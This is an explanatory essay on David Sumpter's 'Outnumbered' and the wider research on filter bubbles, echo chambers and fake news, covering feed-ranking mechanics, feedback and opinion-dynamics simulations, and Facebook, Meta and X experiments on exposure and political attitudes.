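# David Sumpter on filter bubbles, echo chambers and fake news

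## The fears of 2016 and the question Sumpter set out to test

David Sumpter is a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University in Sweden. He models collective behaviour, the patterns that arise when many animals or people respond to one another. He started with bee colonies as a doctoral student in Manchester and has since applied similar mathematics to schools of fish, applauding audiences and housing segregation, according to Uppsala University's *David Sumpter creates structure in apparent randomness* (2020).

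Sumpter's popular book *Outnumbered* (2018) is about the algorithms that companies such as Facebook and Google use to sort people and information. In chapters 9 to 13, in the part titled "Influencing Us", he asks whether those algorithms trap people among views they already hold, and whether fake news (fabricated stories presented as news) swings elections. Elsewhere he examines Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that sold personalised political advertising, and the claims that companies make for artificial intelligence. An early review summarised the book's message as "more hype than reality", which is roughly right about the politics, though Sumpter took several other harms seriously.

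### Sunstein's echo chambers and Pariser's filter bubbles

The older of the two fears came from Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago. In *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein (2001) listed services that let people decide in advance what they would see, including a website where users assembled a personal newscast. He called the end point the "Daily Me", a term he borrowed from Nicholas Negroponte of MIT for a newspaper whose single reader has picked everything in it. Sunstein made the case at book length in *Republic.com* (2001). He thought democracy needs people to come across material they did not choose, and most citizens to share some experiences. City newspapers and the evening news, whatever their faults, had supplied both.

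Sunstein also argued that an echo chamber, a group whose members mostly hear one another's matching views, would make opinions more extreme as well as preserving them. Psychologists had found in over a dozen countries that after people discuss an issue together, they tend to hold more extreme views in the direction they already leaned. Sunstein gave two explanations for this "group polarization". Members of a group that leans one way hear mostly arguments for that side, and they shift towards the dominant position because they want the others to think well of them. Both effects are stronger when members feel they share an identity. Sunstein did not think group polarization was always bad, and he credited it with helping the antislavery and civil rights movements.

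All of that can happen without an algorithm. Ten years later, Eli Pariser, an activist who had run the campaign group MoveOn.org, described the part algorithms play. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), an interview with The Marginalian, he defined the filter bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalised filters construct for each user. In *Eli Pariser on "The Filter Bubble"*, a Democracy Now! broadcast, he said he had befriended conservatives on Facebook to hear what they thought, and found one morning that they had vanished from his page. Facebook's software had dropped them because he was clicking more on progressive links. He also asked two friends to google "Egypt" during the 2011 uprising. One got results about the protests, and the other got travel sites about the pyramids.

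Pariser objected partly because this happens out of sight, so users cannot know what they are missing. He also thought clicks and likes were a bad guide to what matters, because it is easy to "like" a friend's marathon but hard to "like" the tenth year of a war in Afghanistan.

But Pariser's evidence was thin, consisting of a few anecdotes and some searches by friends. His most persistent critic has been Axel Bruns, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology. In *Filter bubble*, Bruns (2019) complained that Pariser never clearly defined the term. He also cited three studies from 2018, in the United States and Germany, in which people with different interests and politics got largely overlapping search results. A later chapter by Bruns, *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation*, adds more recent studies with similar findings. By his account, results differ noticeably only when the searchers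 use different languages or when their location matters to the query. These findings weaken the search half of Pariser's claim. The Facebook half is harder to refute, because Facebook users start from different sets of friends, whereas people who type the same query are searching the same web.

Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute at Oxford distinguishes echo chambers from filter bubbles by their cause. In *The truth behind filter bubbles*, he writes that an echo chamber may result from algorithmic filtering or from something else, but only an algorithm can create a filter bubble. If Pariser is right, a company could fix the problem by changing its software, but if Sunstein is right, people would still sort themselves into like-minded groups with the software switched off.

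### How the fears merged

Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, and the United States elected Donald Trump that November. Many people on the losing sides had not expected these results. A columnist in MoneyWeek's *Brexit* described a friend who asked how anyone could have known, when none of his Facebook friends planned to vote Leave and the news Facebook's algorithms showed him suggested that every sensible person supported Remain. The columnist used the term "filter bubble" for both the influence of his friends and that of the algorithms.

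Many others also blurred the two terms. Three days after Trump's victory, The Next Web (2016) described Facebook as "a sort of filter bubble or echo chamber", on the grounds that people befriend those who share their views, which is Sunstein's mechanism and not Pariser's. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly later wrote that the election had shown the filter bubble "in full force", and counted the company of like-minded people among the bubble's effects. The blurring had begun earlier, since the presenters of Democracy Now! used "echo chamber" when they introduced Pariser in 2011. By 2019 Bruns could point to academic papers that treated the terms as synonyms.

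Fears about fake news followed. On 10 November 2016, Ingram (2016) collected the accusations against Facebook in a Fortune article, *Here's Why Facebook Is Partly to Blame*. Hoaxes about Hillary Clinton had circulated widely, and Bobby Goodlatte, a former Facebook product manager, said that the news feed "optimizes for engagement" and that nonsense is highly engaging. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that someone had "weaponized" filter bubbles to spread misinformation. Mike Masnick of the site Techdirt disagreed, attributing the election result to voters who were reasonably angry with the status quo, and Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, argued that the feed was at least as diverse as the media of the late 1990s. Fortune (2016) reported that on the same day Mark Zuckerberg called it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had influenced the election.

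Fake news is logically separate from filter bubbles. A hoax can spread through a politically mixed network, and a person in a perfect bubble might read only accurate stories. In 2016 people connected the two because they suspected that one piece of software, the ranked news feed, caused both.

### How a ranked news feed works

A news feed is the list of posts that a user sees on opening Facebook or a similar platform. Companies keep the details of how they compile it secret and change them often, but the general procedure is fairly simple.

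1. The software gathers the candidates, which are the recent posts from the user's friends and from the pages and groups the user follows. There are usually far more than anyone will read.
2. It looks up facts about each post and about the user, such as who posted it, how often the user has clicked on that person's posts before, and how other people have reacted. An article on Gizmodo put the number of such "signals" at Facebook above one hundred thousand.
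3. From these it estimates how likely the user is to click on the post, like it, comment on it or share it.
4. It combines the estimates into one score, with more weight on the reactions that the company values most, and sorts the posts by score.
5. It records what the user does with the result and uses that record the next time.

To illustrate the fourth step with invented numbers, suppose a company counts a comment as worth five clicks. A post with a 10% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.30. A post with a 25% chance of a click and no chance of a comment scores 0.25. A story that starts arguments can therefore rank above one that more people would have opened.

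The order of links matters because people rarely reach the bottom of the feed. The Social Media Collective's *The Facebook "It's Not Our Fault" Study* (2015) reviewed Facebook's own data, in which a link at the top of the feed was about 10 to 15% more likely to get a click than the same link in fortieth place. The fifth step is the one that worried Pariser. If a user clicks slightly more on progressive links, the software shows more of them, which gives the user more chances to click on them and leads the software to show still more. Mathematicians call it positive feedback when being chosen makes an item more likely to be chosen again.

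The procedure need not include anything about politics. In *The rise of the social algorithm*, the political scientist David Lazer (2015) noted that Facebook could probably raise engagement by giving its algorithm information about users' ideology and letting it remove stories they would dislike. He found the effects measured by then modest but warned that "a small effect today might become a large effect tomorrow", since the company could change the software at any time.

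### Posting, showing, clicking and believing

Much of the argument since 2016 has gone wrong because people measure one thing and draw conclusions about another. In an imaginary example, a left-leaning user's friends post 100 political stories in a week, 30 of them from conservative outlets. Her feed shows her 50 of the stories, 13 of them conservative. She clicks on eight, one of them conservative, and her views on taxes are the same at the end of the week as at the start.

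The conservative share is 30% of what her friends posted, 26% of what the feed showed her and about 12% of what she clicked on. A researcher who looks only at her clicks will report that she lives in a bubble, while one who looks at what the feed showed her (her exposure) will report that she regularly sees views from the other side, and both will be right. The algorithm accounts only for the drop from 30% to 26%, and her own choices account for the larger drop after that. Her choice of friends may also explain why the share started at 30% rather than 50%. None of the three percentages measures her beliefs.

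Much of the apparent disagreement about echo chambers comes from differences in what researchers count. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) grouped studies by how they measured echo chambers. Researchers who looked for homophily, people's tendency to connect with others like themselves, often found echo chambers, as did those who used computational methods. Those who studied exposure to content, or surveyed people about all the media they use, tended not to find them.

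The last gap, between seeing and believing, is the easiest to overlook. Sunstein's theory requires that what people see changes what they believe, because group polarization is a change of opinion. But when researchers working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, altered what users saw around the 2020 election, political attitudes did not change, according to the Niskanen Center's summary of the results.

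Fletcher warns against comparing a feed with a world in which people pick their news at random, because nobody has ever done that. People chose partisan newspapers long before Facebook existed. An algorithm should be compared with what the same person would have read without it, and by that standard a rather narrow feed might still be an improvement.

### Sumpter's method and his answer

Sumpter, a modeller, approached the question in several ways. He simulated simplified recommendation systems to find out what feedback could do in principle. A master's student, Joakim Johansson, mapped the Twitter connections of several hundred people who followed British newspapers. Sumpter also read the academic literature and talked to people who build the algorithms and to researchers, including Emilio Ferrara of the University of Southern California, who tracks automated accounts. Combining simulations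 with data was sensible, because a simulation can show that a bubble might form but only data can show whether one has. The Twitter study was modest, and Sumpter said in a Prospect article, *Bursting the bubble* (2018), that nobody should consider it comprehensive.

In the abstract of his talk *Reasons why we should NOT worry about fake news, echo chambers*, given at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm on 29 January 2020, Sumpter (2020) recalled that he had reviewed the literature in the summer of 2017 and analysed the algorithms that Google, Facebook and Twitter used at the time. He had found "very little academic evidence to support the uproar", and several high-quality studies that suggested the dangers were overblown.

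Those two claims are not equally strong. In mid-2017 the events were only months old and outsiders had little access to the platforms' data, so a lack of evidence could mean that the danger was small or that hardly anyone had been able to look. The argument therefore has to rely on the high-quality studies, and Facebook's own researchers wrote one of the most important. The talk's title also makes a stronger claim than its abstract, which ends with a call for a "more nuanced approach" to the dangers of algorithms.

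Sumpter's claims in the book are more cautious than its title. In an extract on Literary Hub, he writes that he found "no concrete evidence" that the spread of fake news changes the course of elections, and that people's hobbies and interests expose them to opinions from outside their bubbles. But he does not say that the algorithms are harmless or neutral. He had come to think that "also liked", his name for recommending what earlier users with similar choices bought, clicked or liked, dominated life online and led to runaway feedback. He says he was disillusioned with Google and unimpressed by Facebook before he looked at the political data, which makes it harder to dismiss him as an apologist for the companies.

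Some of the harms Sumpter accepted were commercial. His example is a site run by a man he calls CCTV Simon, full of original, grammatical and useless text about security cameras. Such sites exist to catch people searching for a product and send them to Amazon, which pays the owner a commission. Google's algorithm could not distinguish this text from real advice because it did not understand the words. In Prospect he called algorithmic discrimination and bias "very real and important", and he granted that echo chambers exist around pseudo-science, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism. He also thought it plausible that a government with enough resources could sway an election, though he saw no credible evidence that Russia's adverts had done so in 2016.

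Sumpter himself asked why fake news should not swamp politics if useless reviews can swamp a search for cameras. He offered two reasons. First, fake news earns much less money, because a fake-news site has little to sell beyond Trump memorabilia, whereas a review site can earn from anything on Amazon. Second, people care about politics. Hardly anyone writes about security cameras out of personal interest, but a great many people post sincere political opinions, and Sumpter thought the volume of these was bound to expose everyone to contrary views. This second reason is weaker than it sounds, because contrary opinions help only if the feed passes them on, and that depends on how strongly "also liked" narrows what each person sees.

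## How recommendation can narrow what people see: the simulations

### Early likes and near-random winners

Sumpter took the name "also liked" from Amazon, which tells shoppers what else the buyers of an item bought. In chapters 9 and 10 of his book, he ran a few simple simulations of such a system. *Also Liked* (2024), a post on the blog Potions for Muggles, summarises them. A shop has many items but can recommend only a few. At the start hardly anyone has bought anything, so a handful of early likes determine which items are recommended. Later shoppers mostly choose from what they notice, so the recommended items collect more likes and keep their places. Items that began slightly ahead become bestsellers. This happens even with a short list of items, and the early advantage grows much larger when there are thousands or millions.

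The early likes may have little to do with quality. Brian Clegg, reviewing *Outnumbered*, highlighted the finding that "also liked" produces near-random winners, such as YouTube stars whose success nobody can explain. In *How I stopped worrying and learned to love algorithms*, Sumpter found it worrying that success online is "only partially related to talent", but added that this is a consolation when we fail.

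If everyone's likes go into one pool, everyone sees the same popular items. This is not yet a filter bubble, and it is nearly the opposite of Pariser's complaint. It might even give people some of the shared experience that Sunstein feared they would lose.

### Citations and ants

Sumpter found a similar pattern in academic citations. He plotted the proportion of articles against the number of times other researchers had cited them, with both axes on a logarithmic scale, and got a straight line. Such a line indicates a power law, for which *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (2004) gives the formula p(x) = Cx^(−α), where p(x) is the share of items of size x, and C and α are constants. If α were 3, for example, articles with 200 citations would be an eighth as common as articles with 100. Human heights don't follow a power law, since most people are close to the average and nobody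 is ten times as tall as anyone else, whereas one article can easily have a thousand times as many citations as another.

"Power laws are a sign of vast inequality", Sumpter wrote, and he thought life online was making inequality worse. Researchers cite articles that others have already cited, and universities reward them with scores based on citation counts, so famous researchers become more famous.

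The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *So, You Think You Have a Power Law?* (2010), lists this inequality among the basic properties of power laws, but he criticises careless ways of identifying them. Other distributions can also look straight on logarithmic axes, and even a genuine power law is not evidence of a particular cause. City populations and word frequencies are classic examples of power laws, and recommendation software explains neither. The citation data are therefore consistent with Sumpter's account of feedback but do not confirm it.

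His other comparison came from his work on animals. An ant that finds food leaves a chemical trail. Other ants follow it without needing to know the way and add to it, and the stronger trail attracts still more ants. But army ants are blind, and if a trail loops back on itself they can go round and round, as Amaze Lab's *These Army Ants Are Trapped in a Death Circle!* (2024) explains. In the extract on Literary Hub, Sumpter says this circling is a side effect of the ants' remarkable ability to collect food, just as Google's occasional offensive or false results are a side effect of its ability to find things. He describes automated accounts as "fake ants", which lay a trail to nothing that is meant to attract real users.

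The comparison with ant trails shows why nobody can simply remove the fault and keep the benefit, but it has a limit. Ant trails evaporate, so an old lead fades unless ants keep renewing it, whereas a count of total sales or citations never falls. The more heavily a company favours recent posts, the more its feed behaves like a trail rather than a running total.

### One reader and two newspapers

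In chapter 11 Sumpter turned from what a crowd sees to what one user sees. If software chooses a user's stories based on that user's own clicks, even someone with no initial preference can drift to one side, because a few chance clicks are enough to start the feedback that worried Pariser.

How far the user drifts depends on how strongly the software responds to clicks. The following illustration is not Sumpter's. A reader's feed has one slot, which the software fills with a story from either a left-wing or a right-wing newspaper, and she clicks on whatever appears. Each paper starts with one click. Under a proportional rule, a paper's chance of getting the slot is proportional to its clicks so far, and under a squared rule, it is proportional to the square of those clicks.

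| Clicks so far | Leader's chance of the next display, proportional rule | Leader's chance of the next display, squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2:1 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 3:1 | 3/4 | 9/10 |
| 9:1 | 9/10 | 81/82 |

Under the proportional rule, a paper with three quarters of the clicks gets three quarters of the next displays, so on average its share stays the same. Each new click changes the share less than the one before, because the total keeps growing. The share therefore fluctuates early on, then settles near whatever value it has reached. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. If each paper starts with one click, every final split is equally likely, so about one reader in five ends up with a feed at least as lopsided as 90:10.

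Under the squared rule, a paper with three quarters of the clicks gets nine tenths of the next displays, so its share of clicks tends to rise, and its share of displays rises with it. An even split is unstable because a small lead for either paper tends to grow. Once one paper leads 2:1, there is a 54% chance that the reader never sees the other paper again, and eventually one of the two gets every display.

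Real readers have preferences, but the squared rule can override them. Suppose a reader would click on 10% of the stories she sees from paper A and 8% of those from paper B. Once B has more than 1.25 times as many clicks as A, its lead tends to grow even though she prefers A. The proportional rule would gradually favour A.

If the reader begins with 100 clicks on each paper rather than one, the proportional rule will almost always leave each paper with between 43% and 57% of her clicks. The squared rule still ends with one paper dominant, but takes much longer.

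So feedback alone can narrow a feed, even if the reader has no bias. But a model like this cannot establish how much real feeds narrow, because its results range from almost no narrowing to complete narrowing, depending on the numbers the modeller picks. According to The Society Pages, Facebook's researchers said ranking reduced opposing content by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives, far less than under the squared rule. In Uppsala University's *Outnumbered by algorithms*, Sumpter calls for more research on "how – and how much" algorithms influence decisions.

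### Why politics might differ from shopping

Sumpter thought spammers would not do to political discussion what they had done to security-camera reviews, because they earn little from politics and a great many people post sincere opinions about it. In Uppsala University's *Algorithms have a level of intelligence just below that of a bacterium* (2018), he said that trusting the first product review one finds is "more dangerous" than fake news.

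The newspaper example helps show when his two reasons work. If spammers have little to gain, the software has less junk to promote, which helps under any ranking rule. The sincere posters help only under some rules. They give each side a large stock of posts and likes, much as the reader above might start with 100 clicks on each paper. That would keep a feed near balance if the software responded to clicks in proportion. If it responded more strongly, the sincere posters would only delay one side's dominance of the feed.

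Sumpter also suggested that bubbles meet resistance as they grow. When a conspiracy theory becomes popular, outsiders notice it and argue back, and if enough of them like one another's replies, "also liked" starts to promote the rebuttals. Useless camera reviews seldom provoke such a response. This sensible point is missing from the simplest feedback models, but sceptics must see the theory before they can rebut it, and a highly personalised feed would show it to them last.

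### Models in which opinions change

The reader with two newspapers changes what she clicks on but not what she thinks. Modellers study beliefs using opinion dynamics, mathematical models of how people's views change as they encounter the views of others.

In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (2018), Perra and Rocha simulated 100,000 users, each holding opinion A or B, in fixed networks of friends. When a user becomes active, she posts her opinion to her friends and then looks at up to 20 of their posts. If 30% of those posts favour A, she adopts A with probability 0.3. Perra and Rocha compared feeds that picked posts at random, showed the oldest first, showed the newest first, or put posts matching the user's current opinion at the top.

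When the population started evenly split, it stayed that way under all four feeds. When A started with 20%, the random and time-ordered feeds left it there, but the feed sorted by opinion cut it to between 6% and 9%, depending on the network. Most of the fall came in the first 200 time steps, and the minority then survived at the lower level. People in the majority have enough friends who agree with them to fill their feeds, so they may never see an A post and so cannot convert, while people in the minority run out of posts they agree with and see the other side's as well.

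People can be in bubbles even when the total stays at 50:50, because drifts in opposite directions cancel out. Perra and Rocha found echo chambers and polarisation in networks where friends clustered together. They also found that a platform could shift the whole population by inserting even a few posts for one opinion into everyone's feed. That risk comes from deliberate intervention rather than accidental feedback, and it fits Sumpter's concession that a determined government might sway an election.

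Perra and Rocha kept friendships fixed, but real users can unfollow people who annoy them. Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019) included unfollowing in their model in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*. In their main runs, 100 users hold opinions between −1 and +1, and each sees the ten latest messages from the people they follow. A user moves towards the average of the messages within 0.4 of her own opinion and ignores the rest. If her opinion is 0.1 and she sees messages at 0.3, 0.4 and −0.6, she averages the first two to get 0.35. With the influence strength set to 0.5, she moves halfway there, to 0.225. She may also unfollow whoever sent the message at −0.6 and follow someone else.

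The network typically split into two separate groups, each with uniform opinions. Sasahara and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the replacement account: at random, from accounts whose messages had been reposted, or from recommended accounts that had recently posted agreeable messages. The end state was much the same each time, but the network reached it more than twice as fast when like-minded accounts were recommended. In this model, at least, the algorithm speeds up the formation of echo chambers that would have formed anyway. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How social media echo chambers emerge* describes a model by Christian Blex and Taha Yasseri with a similar result, in which even strong algorithmic intervention may fail to prevent the split.

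In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) replaced the simple rules with language models. Each of 500 simulated users was a copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a persona based on a respondent to a large American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow each other, and they sorted themselves heavily by party. Roughly 92% of follow links stayed within a political group, and the most-followed tenth of users collected 75 to 80% of all followers.

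Larooij and Törnberg write that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms, which is not quite right. Half of each user's feed came from people the user followed, but the other half was posts by strangers, weighted towards those with many reposts. A variant that showed the strangers' posts in chronological order provides better evidence. Removing the popularity ranking weakened the runaway success that Sumpter had simulated, and the most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203, but the partisan sorting into echo chambers did not decrease. The change also slightly strengthened the link between having extreme views and followers. Showing users more posts from the other party changed little, because they kept engaging with their own side.

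This is some of the best support for treating inequality of attention and political bubbles as separate problems, but it comes from a simulation. A language model that has learned what Republicans and Democrats are supposed to be like may follow the party line more faithfully than real Republicans and Democrats do. Two other language models gave similar results, but they could share the same stereotypes. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge the risk of bias and the difficulty of checking such simulations against data.

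All these models leave out, or play down, the fact that most users rarely post. In *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media*, Theologis, Gionis and colleagues (2026) added this fact to a standard model in which each person has a fixed inner opinion and an expressed opinion that mixes the inner one with what others express. Suppose someone's inner opinion is 0.2, she gives it half the weight, and her friends' expressed opinions average 0.8. When her friends post, she expresses 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. If they then fall silent, the model replaces their average with her own last expressed opinion, and her new one is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. When they post again, her expressed opinion rises again.

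In the standard version of the model, everybody posts and reads at every step, and opinions settle down. Theologis and colleagues proved that when people post and read irregularly, opinions never settle but fluctuate around a stable average. A snapshot of a network may therefore capture a temporary swing. The model is also relevant to Sumpter's sincere posters. If a tiny minority writes most of the posts, even a huge volume of political opinion may not represent the range of views among people who only read.

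### "The Ten Equations"

Sumpter sounded more worried in *The Ten Equations that Rule the World* (2020). His Big Issue article promoting the book, *How a simple equation rules the world*, describes what he calls the Influencer Equation, the mathematics behind Google's original search engine. The equation ranks web pages by how often a program would visit them if it followed links at random. If pages A and B link only to C, and C links equally to both, the program will spend half its time at C and a quarter at each of the others, so C ranks first. Sumpter says that because the equation ignores what the pages contain, it "warps our view of the world", and that Instagram stars likewise "are popular because they are popular".

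Sumpter is harsher about YouTube. In 2012 many visitors left after a short clip, so three of the company's engineers trained a neural network to predict how long each user would watch a given video. Sumpter calls the network a "funnel". By 2019 YouTube had 20 times as many views as before the project, and 70% of them came from recommendations. He writes that anyone who clicks on suggested videos and thinks they are exploring their own interests is "sadly misguided", because YouTube has become something like traditional television with an AI choosing the schedule.

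The 70% figure shows how people reached the videos, but not what they would have watched otherwise. If the funnel learns each viewer's habits, popularity cannot be the only factor in its recommendations, so the Influencer Equation describes at most part of how these platforms work.

Sumpter had not really changed his mind about popularity, since he had already written about runaway feedback and online inequality in 2018, but he had changed his tone about who is in charge. *How I stopped worrying*, an extract from the 2018 book, ends with the claim that "it is us who control the algorithms", at least for now, whereas the Big Issue article refers to the equations companies use "to control us". Some of this change may be salesmanship, since the 2018 book offered reassurance and the later one promised secret knowledge. He also did not extend the alarm to politics. In January of the same year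 as the article, he gave a talk in Stockholm on why not to worry about echo chambers. He could consistently hold both positions if people's political views are firmer than their taste in videos. But YouTube recommends political videos too, and he does not explain in the article why a funnel that chooses people's entertainment would not also affect their politics.

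## Whether people see opposing views and whether the feed changes them

### Sumpter's contacts on Twitter

Sumpter's student Joakim Johansson mapped the Twitter connections of newspaper followers in 2017 to find out how politically mixed people's contacts are. The newspapers had taken sides in the 2016 referendum (for example, the Guardian and the Financial Times backed Remain, and the Daily Mail backed Leave), so the papers users followed roughly indicated their politics.

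Johansson began with Sumpter, who described the result in Prospect. Part of Sumpter's network was a tight cluster of scientists who followed one another, complained about research funding and followed pro-Remain newspapers. Another part was football contacts he had picked up more or less at random, often after enjoying an exchange about a match. They followed newspapers on both sides.

Johansson found a similar pattern among several hundred other users. Each typically had one or two tight clusters of connections, some close to Remain papers and others to Leave papers, plus scattered links to people with very different politics. Sumpter concluded that people can have like-minded friends without being confined to them.

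The study has several weaknesses besides its size. Everyone in it followed at least one newspaper, so it left out people who avoid the news. People can also follow the Daily Mail without agreeing with it. Most importantly, Johansson mapped who followed whom, not what Twitter displayed. If the software gives a higher rank to accounts a user often interacts with, the scattered contacts may appear further down the feed. Following a Leave voter who tweets only about football also doesn't expose Sumpter to any arguments for Leave.

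Some evidence suggests that loose contacts matter anyway. The political scientist Robert Huckfeldt found that political views spread between groups through shared hobbies. Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, in *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), cited their earlier finding that much of what people see and share on Facebook comes from friends they interact with less often. Common interests may also make disagreement easier to accept. In an experiment described in Arsekin's *Want to Reduce Political Polarization?*, people were more open to opposing arguments from someone they felt close to, and pointing out incidental things in common helped. But interacting with someone of opposite views greatly reduced that closeness.

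### Ten million Facebook users

Facebook had the data Johansson lacked on what users were shown. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who all worked for the company, studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. The study covered six months from July 2014. They looked only at "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, and scored each story by the average politics of the people who shared it. They counted a story as cross-cutting if it was shared mainly by people on the other side.

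Counting only friends who stated their politics, about 20% of a typical liberal's friends were conservative, and 18% of a typical conservative's friends were liberal. The feed's ranking made liberals 8% less likely to see a story that opposed their views than one that agreed with them, and conservatives 5% less likely. Of the stories they saw, liberals were 6% less likely to click on an opposing one, and conservatives 17% less likely.

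The table gives the cross-cutting share of hard news at each stage. Bakshy and colleagues reported the first two rows, and the last two are rough calculations from their percentages.

| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 22% | about 34% |
| Clicked on | about 21% | about 30% |

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than the algorithm did. If "choices" means clicks, the numbers support this for conservatives but not for liberals, as Nathan Jurgenson, a sociologist who worked for Snapchat, pointed out in The Society Pages. The effects of clicks and the algorithm are both small compared with the drop from 45% to 24% that came from liberals' choice of friends.

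Jurgenson and Christian Sandvig, of the University of Michigan, also objected to the sample. In his post for the Social Media Collective, Sandvig worked out that only 9% of Facebook users stated their politics, and fewer than half of those did so in a form the researchers could use. That left about 4% of users, who also had to log in at least four days a week to be included. These users may well treat political news differently from everyone else.

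Facebook's researchers replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that their sample made up 25% of active American adults on the site, a narrower group than all users. They conceded that the sample was more male and more active than the rest, and mentioned a preliminary finding that users with weaker political leanings had more cross-cutting news at every stage. If that extends to people who state no politics, the study exaggerated how narrow the average feed was, and its unusual sample helps Sumpter's argument.

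The critics also objected to treating ranking and choice as alternatives, because their effects combine. Sandvig compared the paper to a study of whether smoking is less dangerous than coal mining, carried out on coal miners who smoke. Users choose from what the software has already filtered, so the two reductions multiply. For liberals, 0.92 × 0.94 is about 0.86, so a cross-cutting story is about 14% less likely than an agreeable one to be both shown and clicked. For conservatives, the figure is about 21%.

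Those numbers are still modest. Jurgenson's objection is harder to answer, because he argued that ranking changes later choices. People share things partly to get likes, and if cross-cutting stories reach fewer people and get fewer likes, users learn to stop posting them. The drop would then appear in the table as a choice by friends, although the algorithm had helped cause it. Outsiders could not check this, because only researchers at Facebook had access to the data. Pariser complained about that restriction, according to Ingram (2015) in *Facebook 'filter bubble' study raises more questions than it answers*.

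### Do the data answer Sumpter's own model?

In Sumpter's simulation, a feed narrows because the software keeps responding to the user's clicks. Johansson's data cannot test this because they don't record what users clicked or were shown. The Facebook data allow a partial test. About 21% of liberals' clicks on hard news went to cross-cutting stories. If the software had followed the squared rule from the example with two newspapers, only about 7% of their feed would have been cross-cutting. The actual share was about 22%, close to what the proportional rule would give.

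But these are averages. A quarter of the liberals had 9% or fewer conservatives among the friends who stated their politics, so their feeds may have been much narrower than the table suggests. The data also cover only six months and one version of the software. Sumpter could fairly say that the typical politically minded Facebook user of 2014 was not in a bubble, but he had not ruled out runaway feedback for a minority.

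### Emotional contagion

In January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on whether a feed changes people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) altered the feeds of 689,003 users for one week. Some users had a share of their friends' posts containing positive words hidden from them, and others had a share of those containing negative words hidden. Each post with the targeted words had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users wrote.

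When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06 points. Kramer put the effect at one emotional word fewer per thousand, according to The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment*. The study had so many users that even changes this small were statistically clear. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% less overall, arguably the more noticeable change.

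Facebook had not asked the users for specific consent and relied on the terms they had accepted when they joined. Verma (2014), the journal's editor, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that this might not fully respect the principles of informed consent. Many people were alarmed that the company could manipulate emotions at all. But the result fits Sumpter's general view that the algorithms have real effects, though smaller ones than people fear. Word counts are also a crude measure of mood, since "not happy" contains a positive word and users may copy their friends' tone without feeling the same way.

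### Switching off the algorithm in 2020

Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested whether changing what Facebook and Instagram users saw affected their political attitudes. They published their first results in 2023. They gave some users a chronological feed. For other groups, they removed reshared posts, removed political adverts or reduced content from like-minded sources. In their review of earlier work in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note that none of these changes measurably affected polarisation or the other political attitudes tested.

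Brendan Nyhan and colleagues came closest to testing Sunstein's theory directly when they cut the like-minded content shown to some 23,000 Facebook users by about a third for three months. The expected fall in polarised and extreme attitudes did not appear, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field.

The chronological feed did change what people saw. Facebook's usual ranking had shown them more like-minded and uncivil posts and less political content, according to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025). The review also finds the test flawed, because a chronological feed still contains posts that friends found in their own ranked feeds and shared, so the algorithm still influenced what users saw.

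Meta had introduced emergency measures to limit misinformation around the election, and these overlapped with the experiment. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that the measures had temporarily reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, so the comparison made Facebook's ordinary algorithm look better than it was. Their criticism applies most directly to the findings about untrustworthy news. It does not explain why cutting like-minded content did not change attitudes, but it makes generalising from those months to quieter times risky.

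### Switching it on

All of these experiments took something away from people who had already used a ranked feed, often for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues also tested the opposite change in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Nature, 2026). In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

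Political attitudes did not change among people who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, as in the Meta studies. But people who moved the other way became more conservative on several current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view President Zelensky of Ukraine positively. An index of all the policy and news questions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but not trivial for seven weeks. Party identification and dislike of the other party did not change.

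Switching the algorithm on probably has a different effect from switching it off because of whom people follow. In the group that moved to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed at least one account the researchers had classified as conservative, against 8.0% in the group that stayed on the chronological feed. People who follow an activist in the algorithmic feed will still get the activist's posts in a chronological one. If that is what happened, the null results from 2020 show only that removing the ranking for a few months did not undo any effect it had already had. This would also support Jurgenson's objection to treating people's networks as their own free choice.

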